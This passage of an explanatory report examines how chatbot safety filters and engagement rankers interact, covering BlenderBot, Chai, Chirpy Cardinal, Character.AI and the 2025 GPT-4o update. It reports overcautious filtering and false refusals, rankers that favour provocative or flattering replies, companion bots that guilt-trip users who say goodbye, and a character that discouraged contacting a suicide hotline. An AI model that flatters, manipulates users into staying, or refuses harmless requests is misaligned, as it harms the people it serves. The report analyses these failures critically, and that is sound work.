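The margins of error are between 4 and 7 percentage points, so suggesting a new topic made no clear difference to avoidance. Using the person's name clearly reduced repeat offenses when the socialbot avoided the subject, but increased them when it asked for a reason. The researchers suspect that a question addressed to someone by name prompts them to defend what they said. The socialbot could name only users who had told it their name. Those users may have been more cooperative to begin with, which could explain the reduction but not the increase.

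The researchers conclude that avoidance with the user's name and a new topic works better than empathy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they never tried empathy with the name. Among the responses without a name, empathy had the lowest rate.

Repeat offenses are also an incomplete measure of success. A user who ends the conversation cannot offend again, so a reply that drives people away could score well.

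Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) report in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, a later paper with the same main title, that the next version of Chirpy Cardinal responded to abuse with a calming statement, the user's name and a new topic. For users with personal problems, it asked questions such as "When did you start feeling this way?" and offered sympathy such as "I see, that sounds difficult."

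The team also wrote openings for the language model to complete. For example, after "That sounds frustrating. I hope that," the model might add "she feels better soon." An operator could use the same technique to generate a new reply after a rejection, since the model is less likely to write something cruel after a kind opening.

### Blocking words during generation

An operator can also try to prevent unsafe candidates, so that the filter has less to reject. The simplest method is to block listed words and phrases while the model is writing. If the next word would complete a listed phrase, the model has to choose a different word.

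When a word is blocked, the model may rephrase the same idea, so that "Good, dogs are disgusting" becomes "Good, I can't stand dogs." Blocking words hardly affected how closely BlenderBot's replies resembled people's, but it did little to make them safer, so Xu and colleagues did not pursue the method further.

The later Chirpy Cardinal also prevented its model from producing certain words and categories of content. Chi and colleagues warn that a badly designed list can marginalize communities by blocking topics people should be able to discuss.

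### Training the model on safe replies

Another approach is to change what the model learns, most obviously by deleting offensive material from the training data. Xu and colleagues tested this on small, 400-million-parameter models using Reddit conversations.

Deleting every example with a flagged message or reply left 70% of the data and reduced flagged replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. Deleting everything by authors with many flagged posts left only 30% of the data, but 11.1% of replies were still flagged. The researchers suggest that many people who are usually polite occasionally write something offensive.

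A model trained only on polite conversations has not learned how to respond to an offensive message and may copy the user's language. "Baked-in" safety addresses this by keeping the offensive messages in the training data and changing the replies.

In this method, a safety classifier first checks every conversation in the training data. If it flags the latest message or the reply to it, the researchers replace the reply with a canned one or a change of subject. In one example, the reply to an insult about someone's looks changes from "So are you!" to a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding. The researchers then train the model in the usual way, and it no longer needs the classifier during conversations.

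This saves computing power. It also makes the safeguard harder to remove from a model that anyone can download, because there is no separate filter to switch off. But an operator cannot adjust a threshold afterward and may have to retrain the model to make it less cautious.

How cautious the model becomes depends on how often the altered examples appear in training. Xu and colleagues tried several weights for these examples with the full-size BlenderBot. "Friendly chat" here means conversations between crowdworkers who were told not to use toxic language.

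| Weight on altered examples | Flagged replies to Reddit messages | Subject changes on Reddit | Subject changes in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 12.6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% | 0.2% |

With the highest weight, BlenderBot tried to change the subject in two-thirds of its replies to Reddit messages. The classifier flagged only 16.5% of the human replies to those messages. Some of the messages were offensive, but many of the subject changes were probably unnecessary. A developer who tested the model only on friendly chat would not notice the problem.

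In an adversarial test, training BlenderBot to avoid unsafe replies raised the share of its replies that people found acceptable from 55.0% to 75.6%, but using the same classifier as a live filter raised it to 87.2%. Training can therefore reduce the number of unsafe candidates without making the filter redundant. Meta's annotators check its character chatbots for false refusals, a newer form of the overcaution that leads filters to reject acceptable replies.

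Xu and colleagues also tried keeping unsafe replies in the training data. They labeled each example as safe or unsafe, then always asked the trained model for a safe reply. In a small model, this reduced flagged replies from 16.1% to 6.1%. In the full-size BlenderBot, where they added the labels only in a later stage of training, the rate fell less, from 10.0% to 8.0%.

### Filtering a reply while the user reads it

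Many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model writes it, which makes it harder to filter whole replies. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes six seconds, and a filter that waits for the end leaves the user with a blank screen for at least that long. If the chatbot shows the words immediately, the user may read something harmful before the filter has checked it.

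According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), some systems run an ordinary classifier on an unfinished reply as though it were complete. This can cause mistakes, such as classifying "I hope she died" as cruel when the full sentence would have been "I hope she died peacefully."

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) proposes a monitor that runs alongside the chatbot and judges each token as it arrives. The monitor learns from labels for both individual tokens and whole replies, so it can use what it learned from complete replies to interpret partial ones. Its training data contains about 29,000 labeled pairs.

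*SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise between checking every token and waiting for the whole reply. While the chatbot writes one sentence, the guard checks the text up to the end of the previous one. The user sees only sentences that have passed. For a reply of 60 tokens in four sentences, the three approaches compare as follows.

| When the filter checks | Number of checks | Wait before the user sees anything | Main weakness |
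|---|---|---|---|
| After every token | 60 | Almost none | Judges fragments |
| After every sentence | 4 | About one sentence | Misses harm that depends on a later sentence |
| After the whole reply | 1 | The whole reply | Too slow for long replies |

Frequent checks also create more opportunities for false positives. If the filter had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each token, and these errors were independent, it would interrupt 5.8% of harmless 60-token replies. Requiring two flags in a row, as Qwen3Guard does, would reduce this to less than 0.01%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because a misleading phrase can cause errors on several consecutive tokens.

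*Predict, Don't React* (2026) tries to forecast whether a partial reply will become unsafe. Its timing test uses 813 unsafe replies. The labels show roughly which sentence introduces the harm but not the exact word, so the test can't determine precisely whether a filter acted in time.

Checking only the user's message, before the chatbot writes anything, would avoid the problem but create another. According to *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, such a filter has to reject any message that might lead some model to say something harmful. It could therefore block a message about suicide even if the chatbot would have answered it well. The paper recommends checking the partial reply at a few points instead.

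If a filter stops a reply halfway, the chatbot still has to finish its turn. Deleting text the user has already read draws attention to it, and a sentence that breaks off is confusing. Finishing is easier if the chatbot shows only complete sentences. If the filter rejects everything after "I'm so sorry," the chatbot can stop there.

### How many good replies a filter removes

The table shows what a filter that catches 90% of unsafe replies and rejects 5% of safe ones would do to 10,000 candidates.

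| | Removed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

As with Iris, most removals are mistakes, here about 85%. The filter is still useful because it reduces the share of unsafe replies from 1% to about 0.1%, though it also rejects one safe reply in 20.

These errors accumulate over a conversation. Suppose the chatbot produces one candidate per turn, all its replies are safe, and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of them. The chance that all 15 replies in a conversation survive is 0.95^15, or 46%, so 54% of conversations lose at least one good reply. For conversations with 30 replies, 79% lose at least one.

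Xu and colleagues' counts of subject changes in ordinary conversations with BlenderBot show that rates like these can occur in practice. The last column below assumes that every reply is equally likely to trigger a change.

| Classifier | Replies that changed the subject | Conversations of 15 replies with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 0.3% | 4% |
| Trained on the older safety data | 2.6% | 33% |
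| Dinan and colleagues' multi-turn classifier | 4.9% | 53% |
| Sensitive-topic classifier | 8.0% | 71% |

These rates include more than false positives, partly because the filter also reacted to users' messages. But the differences between classifiers are large, and the one that interrupted least often was also the safest of the four in the adversarial test. People judged 94.4% of the chatbot's replies acceptable when it used that classifier. A better classifier can therefore reduce both wrong rejections and missed unsafe replies.

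False positives are unlikely to be spread evenly across conversations. The filter may reject good replies repeatedly in a conversation about a dead parent and never in one about a football match. If errors cluster like this, fewer than 54% of conversations will lose a good reply, but those that do will lose several. In the extreme case, the same 5% error rate could mean that one conversation in 20 loses every reply and the rest lose none.

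### Why more candidates may not help

Generating several candidates per turn should solve the problem of wrong rejections, since the chatbot needs only one to pass. If the filter rejects 5% of safe candidates and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects two out of two is 0.25%, and the chance that it rejects four out of four is less than one in 100,000.

But the candidates all respond to the same message. Most sympathetic replies to a message about a death will mention the death, and most useful answers to a question about sex will mention sex. A multi-turn classifier also receives the user's message each time it scores a candidate, so a misleading word in that message can affect every candidate's score.

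Suppose the overall false-positive rate is still 5%, but 4% of messages cause the filter to reject every safe reply, and the remaining errors are independent. The table shows how many 15-turn conversations would have at least one turn on which every candidate was safe but the filter rejected them all.

| Candidates per turn | All errors independent | Most errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
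| 2 | 4% | 46% |
| 4 | About 0.01% | 46% |

With shared errors, a second candidate helps a little and the next two make almost no difference.

The medical-topic detector that Sun and colleagues tested is close to this situation. It rejected at least nine in ten safe medical replies, so even if its errors on those replies were otherwise independent, it would reject all four candidates about two-thirds of the time. An operator with such a filter would do better to change the threshold for medical topics or improve the detector than to generate more replies.

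### Testing for overcaution

Over-refusal is a tendency to decline harmless requests. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure it with messages that look dangerous but are not. A typical example would be a question about how to kill a wasps' nest. These tests mainly measure whether the model itself refuses. A filter on the chatbot's replies needs a separate test with harmless replies that look unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* includes such a test.

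The choice of harmless examples can greatly change how well a guard appears to separate harmful messages from harmless ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures the gap between the rates at which guards block the two kinds. For one guard, the gap was 87 percentage points with ordinary harmless messages but only 22 with difficult ones, so its block rate must have been 65 points higher on the difficult ones. For another guard, the gap narrowed by only 9 points.

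*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on defending models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, reports a similar contrast in chemistry. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general knowledge test but 26% from a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the mistakes came partly from a limited understanding of the subject.

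People who confide in a companion chatbot about grief, sex or loneliness are likely to send many difficult but harmless messages. A low false-positive rate on everyday chat may therefore be a poor guide to the experience of the users who depend on the chatbot most. The chemistry results show that an average can hide a large difference, but they can't show what the rate would be for these users.

Paranjape and colleagues used strict, simple methods to block sensitive topics in their socialbot because they wanted to avoid a disaster like Microsoft's Tay. They acknowledge that this ruled out "sincere conversation about difficult topics" and reduced engagement and intimacy. They did not measure this loss, but they found that users were more willing to share their feelings after the socialbot had shared its own.

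### Character.AI

Character.AI, an app for conversations with AI characters, shows how hard it is to measure a filter's effect by how well a company does. The app was popular with teenagers, and its safeguards failed in serious ways. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with its chatbots.

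Shortly afterward, reporters at Futurism found many characters on the app that were devoted to suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that one character acted offended when the reporters said they wanted help from humans, and discouraged them from contacting a suicide hotline. Failing to block such replies is among the worst false negatives a filter can produce.

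More families sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In October 2025, the company began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18, and it ended them over the following months. This was much blunter than a content filter because it removed harmless conversations along with harmful ones. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled several of the lawsuits in 2026.

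On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to keep operating under court supervision. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The court approved rules for an auction on November 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

On December 2, the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the app and planned to keep it running. The sale still needs the court's approval, with a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

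Character.ai's finances do not establish whether the filter caused its bankruptcy, either by being too weak to prevent the lawsuits or by driving users away with stricter rules. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that the company had revenue of $5.3 million in August 2026 and was losing about $8 million to $9 million a month. Computing accounted for 45% of its costs, which implies a computing bill of about $6 million a month, more than its revenue.

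Legal costs worsened Character.ai's financial problems, but the company told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

The company reported about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on the app. These figures are no more helpful because, as Rijo notes, it is unclear from the court filing whether the company measured this engagement before or after the limits on minors.

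Revenue rose while those limits were taking effect, but that doesn't show that they did no harm. The company had only begun selling advertising in mid-2025, and it attributed its growth in subscriptions partly to more marketing. According to Koebler, it had also made the product worse to save money, so a user who found the characters duller might have been noticing the effects of cost-cutting rather than the filter.

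Nobody can infer the filter's effect from the company's bankruptcy, because lawsuits, running costs, age limits and product changes were all affecting the company at the same time. Isolating that effect would require an experiment in which some users had a different filter and everything else stayed the same.

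## How engagement ranking works and where it conflicts with the filter

A ranker predicts which of the remaining candidates will keep the user interested. Its developers train it on past conversations, where they know what the user did next. They first have to choose which behavior counts as a sign of interest, and any behavior they choose will be misleading in some cases.

| Engagement proxy | A reply counts as good if | Misleading case |
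|---|---|---|
| Rating | Someone gives it, or the whole conversation, a high score | A generic reply that works once but not 20 times |
| Continued conversation | The user sends another message | An insult that the user answers |
| Retry | The user doesn't ask for a different version | A dull reply that the user ignores |
| Dissatisfaction | The user doesn't complain, change the subject or leave | A mistake that the user is too polite to mention |
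| Positive reaction | The user's next message sounds happy | Sympathy, which rarely makes a grieving person sound happy |

Microsoft wanted XiaoIce to have long conversations, and the chatbot averaged 23 turns per session. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* warns that a bland question such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen the current conversation, although few people return to a chatbot that talks like this. Microsoft therefore averaged turns per session over one to six months. This average is a better measure of the whole chatbot, but a ranker still needs a signal for each reply.

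### Learning from ratings

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, a socialbot from Montreal that competed in the 2017 Alexa Prize. It had 22 sources of replies. A few replies took priority, such as the answer to "What is your name?" Otherwise, a neural network scored every candidate using 1,458 features of the conversation and the reply, including whether the reply shared any significant words with the user's last message. The network had to finish within 150 milliseconds to avoid frustrating the user.

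The team first trained the ranker on 199,678 crowdworker ratings, from 1 to 5, of how appropriate a reply was. The crowdworkers tended to overrate generic replies, so the team lowered many of those scores. About 46% of the trained ranker's choices were still "poor" or "very poor."

Ratings from Alexa users were closer to what the team wanted to improve, but each covered a whole conversation. The researchers trained a model on 4,340 rated conversations to predict the rating from a single turn, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with the actual ratings. A single misunderstanding at the end could lower a user's rating of an otherwise good conversation, and speech recognition errors added more noise.

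Two other methods looked more promising. The first, called off-policy REINFORCE, makes the ranker more likely to choose replies like those in well-rated conversations. It divides the user's rating among the chatbot's replies:

r_t = 0 if the user's next message is negative, and R / T otherwise

Here r_t is the reward for reply t, R is the user's rating, and T is the number of turns. In a ten-turn conversation with a rating of 4, most replies get a reward of 0.4, but a reply that draws an angry response gets 0.

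The second method, Q-learning, trained the ranker in simulated conversations. The simulator classified the user's latest message by purpose, sentiment and whether it was generic, which gave 60 possible types. It then took a recorded conversation of that type, let the ranker choose a reply, scored the reply with the model trained on crowdworkers' ratings, and predicted the type of the user's next message. The ranker could therefore learn that a risky reply sometimes leads to higher scores later in the conversation.

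The REINFORCE ranker mostly selected safe, generic templates. The Q-learning ranker tended to select more specific material, such as facts and readers' comments from the *Washington Post*. The team compared them in three A/B tests.

| Test in 2017 | Ranker | Average rating | Messages per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 to August 6 | Q-learning | 3.15 | 30.3 |
| | REINFORCE | 2.86 | 37.5 |
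| August 6 to 15 | Q-learning | 2.92 | 31.8 |
| | REINFORCE | 3.06 | 34.5 |
| August 15 to 21 | Q-learning | 3.06 | 33.7 |
| | REINFORCE | 3.03 | 30.9 |

Q-learning was significantly better in the first test, which also included four other rankers. Neither method was significantly better in the later tests, and both average about 3.0 across all three tests when weighted by the approximate number of ratings. Serban and colleagues suggest that the audience changed as children went back to school and users came to expect more. Chance may also explain the early lead, since the best of six rankers was probably somewhat lucky.

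The first test also shows that longer conversations are not always better. The top-rated ranker had the second-shortest conversations of the six rankers, and the researchers suspect that some of REINFORCE's conversations ran long because frustrated users repeated themselves. With every ranker, users rated conversations of fewer than 10 messages higher on average than those of 10 to 19, though each average comes from only 30 to 70 ratings.

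### Learning from complaints

Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal originally chose among 20 candidate replies from its language model by discarding repetitive ones, usually requiring a question, and taking the longest one left. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, tried ranking the candidates by how likely each was to dissatisfy the user.

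One annotator labeled 3,240 messages for signs of user dissatisfaction, such as criticism, requests for clarification, objections about privacy and attempts to end the conversation. Software then scored other messages by the share of the most similar labeled messages that expressed dissatisfaction. For example, a message scored 5/7 if five of the seven nearest labeled messages did.

This gave the researchers scores for the user's response in 393,841 exchanges. They counted about 12% of these responses as dissatisfied. They then trained a version of DialoGPT to predict the score from the chatbot's reply and the conversation before it, without the user's response.

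The predictions correlated with the scores at 0.30. Much of this came from the earlier conversation, because annoyed users tend to stay annoyed. A predictor given only the earlier conversation reached 0.25. The full predictor's output barely correlated with whether the chatbot's reply contained an error.

That is less of a problem when ranking candidates, since they all follow the same conversation. In 270 conversations where a good reply was possible, an evaluator preferred the predictor's choice 46.3% of the time and a random alternative 35.6% of the time, with no preference in the rest. This is a modest improvement, judged by one person, over a random candidate rather than the old rule's choice.

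Dissatisfaction is a weak signal partly because users are forgiving. In a random sample of 100 replies, 53 contained an error, but users immediately complained or otherwise showed dissatisfaction after only eight of those errors. The predictor might also steer a chatbot away from good questions. "What happened?" preceded more dissatisfaction than "Did you have fun?", though it is a natural question to ask someone whose dog has died.

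Other rankers also struggle with realistic candidates. In *MERCY*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023) tested 17 ready-made scoring systems. When people had written the candidates, the best system put an acceptable reply first more than 99% of the time. When chatbots had written them during conversations with people, the best system did so 53.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for random choice. Gao and colleagues' ranker, trained on Reddit comments, scored 49.7%. The crowdworkers who judged the replies overlooked some good ones, which probably lowered every system's score slightly.

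### Chai's live tests

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained a ranker on its users' behavior, which was much cheaper than paying annotators.

Chai's chatbot was a six-billion-parameter model that the company had trained further on novels, because training on ordinary conversations made it bland. It generated four candidate replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model chose one. The simplest label for training the reward model counted a reply as good if the user sent at least K more messages, so the last K replies in each conversation counted as bad. Some replies were therefore labeled bad when the user had left for an unrelated reason, such as dinner, but these errors should partly average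 out over millions of conversations.

The company compared three versions of the ranker with no ranker at all, using new users, and followed them for 30 days.

| What the ranker predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

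These are relative changes, so an increase of 30% could mean that 13 users in 100 return instead of 10. The margins of error for the last column are about 4.5 percentage points. The ranker that lengthened conversations most had the worst retention, so an operator that measured only conversation length would have picked it. The ranker that lengthened them least brought back many more users.

According to the paper's abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the main results is 54%. Part of that gain came from switching to a differently trained chatbot. With the usual chatbot, a ranker trained on 12 million examples made conversations 51% longer.

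Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars. A ranker trained to predict whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one trained to predict whether it would get four lengthened them by only 1.2%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones. If so, much of a ranker's benefit may come from screening out bad replies, as a filter does.

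Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by another 13.6%, while adding a two-second delay shortened them by 6.1%. The company kept four candidates to limit computation and waiting time.

These experiments establish that ranking can have a large effect on engagement. They don't measure whether the preferred replies were more or less safe.

### Hard and soft filtering

An operator can combine safety with engagement in several ways. The safety threshold in *LaMDA* is a hard filter, meaning that it removes candidates outright. The model ranks the rest by quality:

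quality = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The model that writes the replies also estimates these probabilities, so each estimate takes only a few extra tokens. It learned to make these estimates from crowdworkers' judgments of 121,000 turns. Crowdworkers labeled a reply interesting if they thought it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, so the label reflects their guess about engagement rather than what users did.

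The triple weight favors a dull reply over a strange one. Here are two possible replies to the news that a dog has died, with invented probabilities.

| Reply | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Equal weights | LaMDA's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I see" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 2.92 |
| "Did she ever bite anyone famous?" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.18 | 1.98 |

With equal weights, the bizarre question wins. LaMDA's weights put "I see" first, though a kind and specific reply would easily beat both.

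A soft filter lowers a candidate's rank without removing it. Sun, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Adding Chit-Chat to Enhance Task-Oriented Dialogues*, used one to find small talk for virtual assistants. A classifier ranked the candidates for each conversation, and a rule moved down any that matched a listed bad pattern, such as a web address or phone number. The top ten went to human annotators, so a candidate with a bad pattern could still reach them if there were few better ones.

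The annotators approved 41% of the candidates they received, compared with about 10% in a pilot study without the filter. The researchers set the size of each change in rank by "engineering intuition." That was safe enough because people checked the results, but nobody checks a chatbot's reply before the user reads it. In the dog example, deducting 0.15 from the cruel reply's engagement score, as SlugBot did for replies that strayed from the topic, would lower it to 0.75, which is still higher than the 0.70 for "I'm so sorry. What was her name?"

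A weighted sum has a similar weakness. Suppose a candidate's score is its engagement plus w times its safety. The cruel reply then scores 0.90 + 0.20w and the kind one 0.70 + 0.98w, so the cruel reply ranks first whenever w is below about 0.26. If w is above 60, "I don't know" ranks first because it is very slightly safer than the kind reply.

The range from 0.26 to 60 is wide, but the operator has to choose a single value of w for all messages. If the best safe reply had an engagement score of 0.25 instead of 0.70, w would have to be at least 0.83 to keep the cruel reply out. A hard threshold excludes the cruel reply in both cases.

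One advantage of soft filtering is that false positives do less damage. If a detector flags every reply about medicine, a hard filter leaves only a canned reply, while a soft filter still lets the chatbot send the best medical answer. It therefore makes sense to use hard thresholds for serious harms and score deductions for minor faults such as straying from the topic.

### How ranking can magnify the filter's mistakes

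Even a hard filter misses some unsafe replies, and their ranking then determines whether they reach the user. The filter in the earlier example, which caught 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly removed 5% of safe ones, cut the unsafe share from 1% of candidates to about 0.11% of those that remained.

If the ranker ignores safety, the chatbot sends an unsafe reply 0.11% of the time. In the worst case, the ranker prefers an unsafe reply whenever there is one. The chance of sending one is then the chance that at least one of the N surviving candidates is unsafe:

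1 − (1 − 0.00106)^N

| Candidates the ranker chooses from | Unsafe replies sent with the filter | Unsafe replies sent without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.42% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.7% | 15% |
| 64 | 6.6% | 47% |

When 16 candidates pass the filter, this chatbot sends more unsafe replies than an unfiltered chatbot that generates one candidate and sends it. To bring the share of sent replies that are unsafe back to 0.11%, the filter would have to catch 99.4% of unsafe candidates instead of 90%, without wrongly removing more safe ones.

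This calculation assumes that each candidate is equally likely to be unsafe, regardless of the others. But unsafe candidates probably cluster around certain messages. If one message in 100 produced only unsafe candidates and the other 99 produced none, ranking would make no difference.

The other big assumption is that the ranker always ranks the unsafe reply first. If it were only three times as likely to pick an unsafe candidate as each safe one, the chatbot would send an unsafe reply about 0.28% of the time.

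Ranking can also act as a second filter. If users dislike unsafe replies and the ranker has learned this perfectly, the chatbot sends an unsafe reply only when all 16 candidates that passed the filter are unsafe, which would almost never happen if the candidates were independent. Which case is closer to reality depends on the users and on the engagement proxy.

### Which proxies favor bad replies

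Pang, Roller and colleagues tested several proxies on the same chatbot in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2024). They used 3.1 million BlenderBot replies from public conversations in 2022 and early 2023, and trained a separate ranker for each proxy. Each ranker then chose among 20 candidate replies.

Crowdworkers compared these choices with the chatbot's usual replies. GPT-3.5 labeled whether each reply was controversial, unfriendly or asking for information, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. In the table, a ranker's lead is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

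| What the ranker predicts about the user's next message | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranker | | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| There is one | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| At least 5 words and not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
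| At least 5 words and positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| At least 5 words and joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Ranking replies by their chance of getting any answer produced the most controversial replies, and crowdworkers liked them no better than the usual ones. The researchers suggest that the ranker had learned to favor replies that provoke people into responding. Ranking by the chance of a joyful answer halved the rate of controversial replies, and crowdworkers also liked the chatbot more.

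The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per row. If so, the rise in unfriendly replies from 9.0% to 12.5% is only seven replies and could easily be chance. The gap in controversial replies between the ranker aimed at getting any answer and the one aimed at joy is 16 points, which is much too large to be chance.

These results are far from both extremes in the calculation above. If 17% of the candidates were controversial, a ranker that always preferred them would send one 98% of the time when choosing from 20. The worst ranker sent one 24.5% of the time, about 1.4 times the usual rate. The same factor would raise the earlier 0.11% to only about 0.15%, not 1.7%. A more accurate ranker could do more damage because it would be better at finding replies that provoke an answer. The factor could also be different for threats or encouragement to self-harm,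 since controversial replies are not necessarily unsafe.

When Pang and colleagues left out replies that were off topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the crowdworkers preferred the rankers' choices by an even wider margin. A filter that removed such replies might therefore make ranking more useful, at least as judged by people reading the conversations.

Rewarding happy answers also has drawbacks. The researchers warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. Suppose a chatbot says "I'm so sorry. What was her name?" to the user whose dog died, and the user answers, "Rosie. She was twelve." The answer isn't joyful, and it has only four words. Every ranker in the table except the one that rewarded any answer would learn from this exchange that the chatbot's reply was bad.

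### Flattery

A ranker that rewards positive reactions may avoid insults but favor flattery. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it much more likely to praise users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update a few days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people sometimes give better feedback to a model that agrees with them. The company believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too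 much on short-term feedback."

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, so it trusted the positive results and released the model. An A/B test that measures what users like is unlikely to detect that a model has learned to please them too much.

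The feedback had shaped the model itself, so OpenAI had no separate ranker to switch off. It first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It promised to test for flattery before future releases and to block a release over problems with the model's behavior, even if A/B tests looked good.

A typical safety filter would probably not have helped. "Quitting your job tonight is a brilliant idea" contains no insult, sexual content or encouragement of self-harm. A compliment may be deserved, so a filter would need to assess whether the idea is good. Detecting that a chatbot calls nearly every idea brilliant would be easier, but that requires checking many replies together.

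### Pressure to stay

Continued conversation is a flawed proxy when users are saying goodbye. If a user writes, "I think I'll log off now," and the chatbot replies, "Good night!", the conversation ends, and a label like Chai's marks the reply as a failure. A reply that makes the user feel guilty enough to send one more message can count as a success. See and Manning acknowledge that every conversation must end at some point, but their labels similarly count "i have to go bye bye" as a sign of dissatisfaction.

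*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) looked at how real apps respond to goodbyes. GPT played the user on six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and said goodbye after the chatbot had replied four times. The researchers recorded the chatbot's next reply, collecting 200 from each app and 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Four of the types are listed here with invented examples.

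| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | "Wait, I was about to tell you a secret" |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "You're leaving me all alone?" |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why are you going? Where will you be?" |
| Ignoring the goodbye | "So anyway, what's your favorite film?" |

A study of finished apps can't establish why the apps send these replies. A ranker that rewards continued conversation could produce them, but so could training on romantic fiction or a character written to be clingy.

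Chatbots can use similar hooks at other times. In a sample conversation from the XiaoIce paper, a user asks the chatbot whether it is human, and it replies that the user will find out after chatting with it more.

Most safety policies have no category for any of this. Adding one may not be enough, since two of the guard models that Liao and colleagues tested missed every case of manipulation even with a suitable policy. Adam's Law covers flattery and pressure to keep talking, but only in its protections for children.

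Operators could also deal with the cause by leaving replies to goodbyes out of the ranker's training data, so that "Good night!" no longer counts as a failure. This should be fairly easy, because goodbyes are easy to recognize. See and Manning trained software to detect eight kinds of user dissatisfaction, and it was best at detecting that a user wanted to stop.

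## How filters are tested against engagement

In 2020, Xu and colleagues used paid raters and came close to isolating a filter's effect on engagement with BlenderBot. Later studies have more realistic conditions, but they either change other things along with the filter or don't change the filter at all.

### Safety and engagingness ratings

To compare how engaging the versions of BlenderBot were, Xu and colleagues had people chat with each one. They then showed crowdworkers two conversations at a time, one with the unfiltered chatbot and one with a modified version, and asked, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

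The safety comparison used 180 conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each version wrote the next reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable. All the filters in the table replaced a rejected reply with a change of subject.

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies when provoked | Raters who preferred it to the unfiltered version | Subject changes in the friendly chats that raters read |
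|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0% | | |
| Filter: Dinan and colleagues' classifier | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| Filter: trained on older safety data | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Filter: trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Filter: sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
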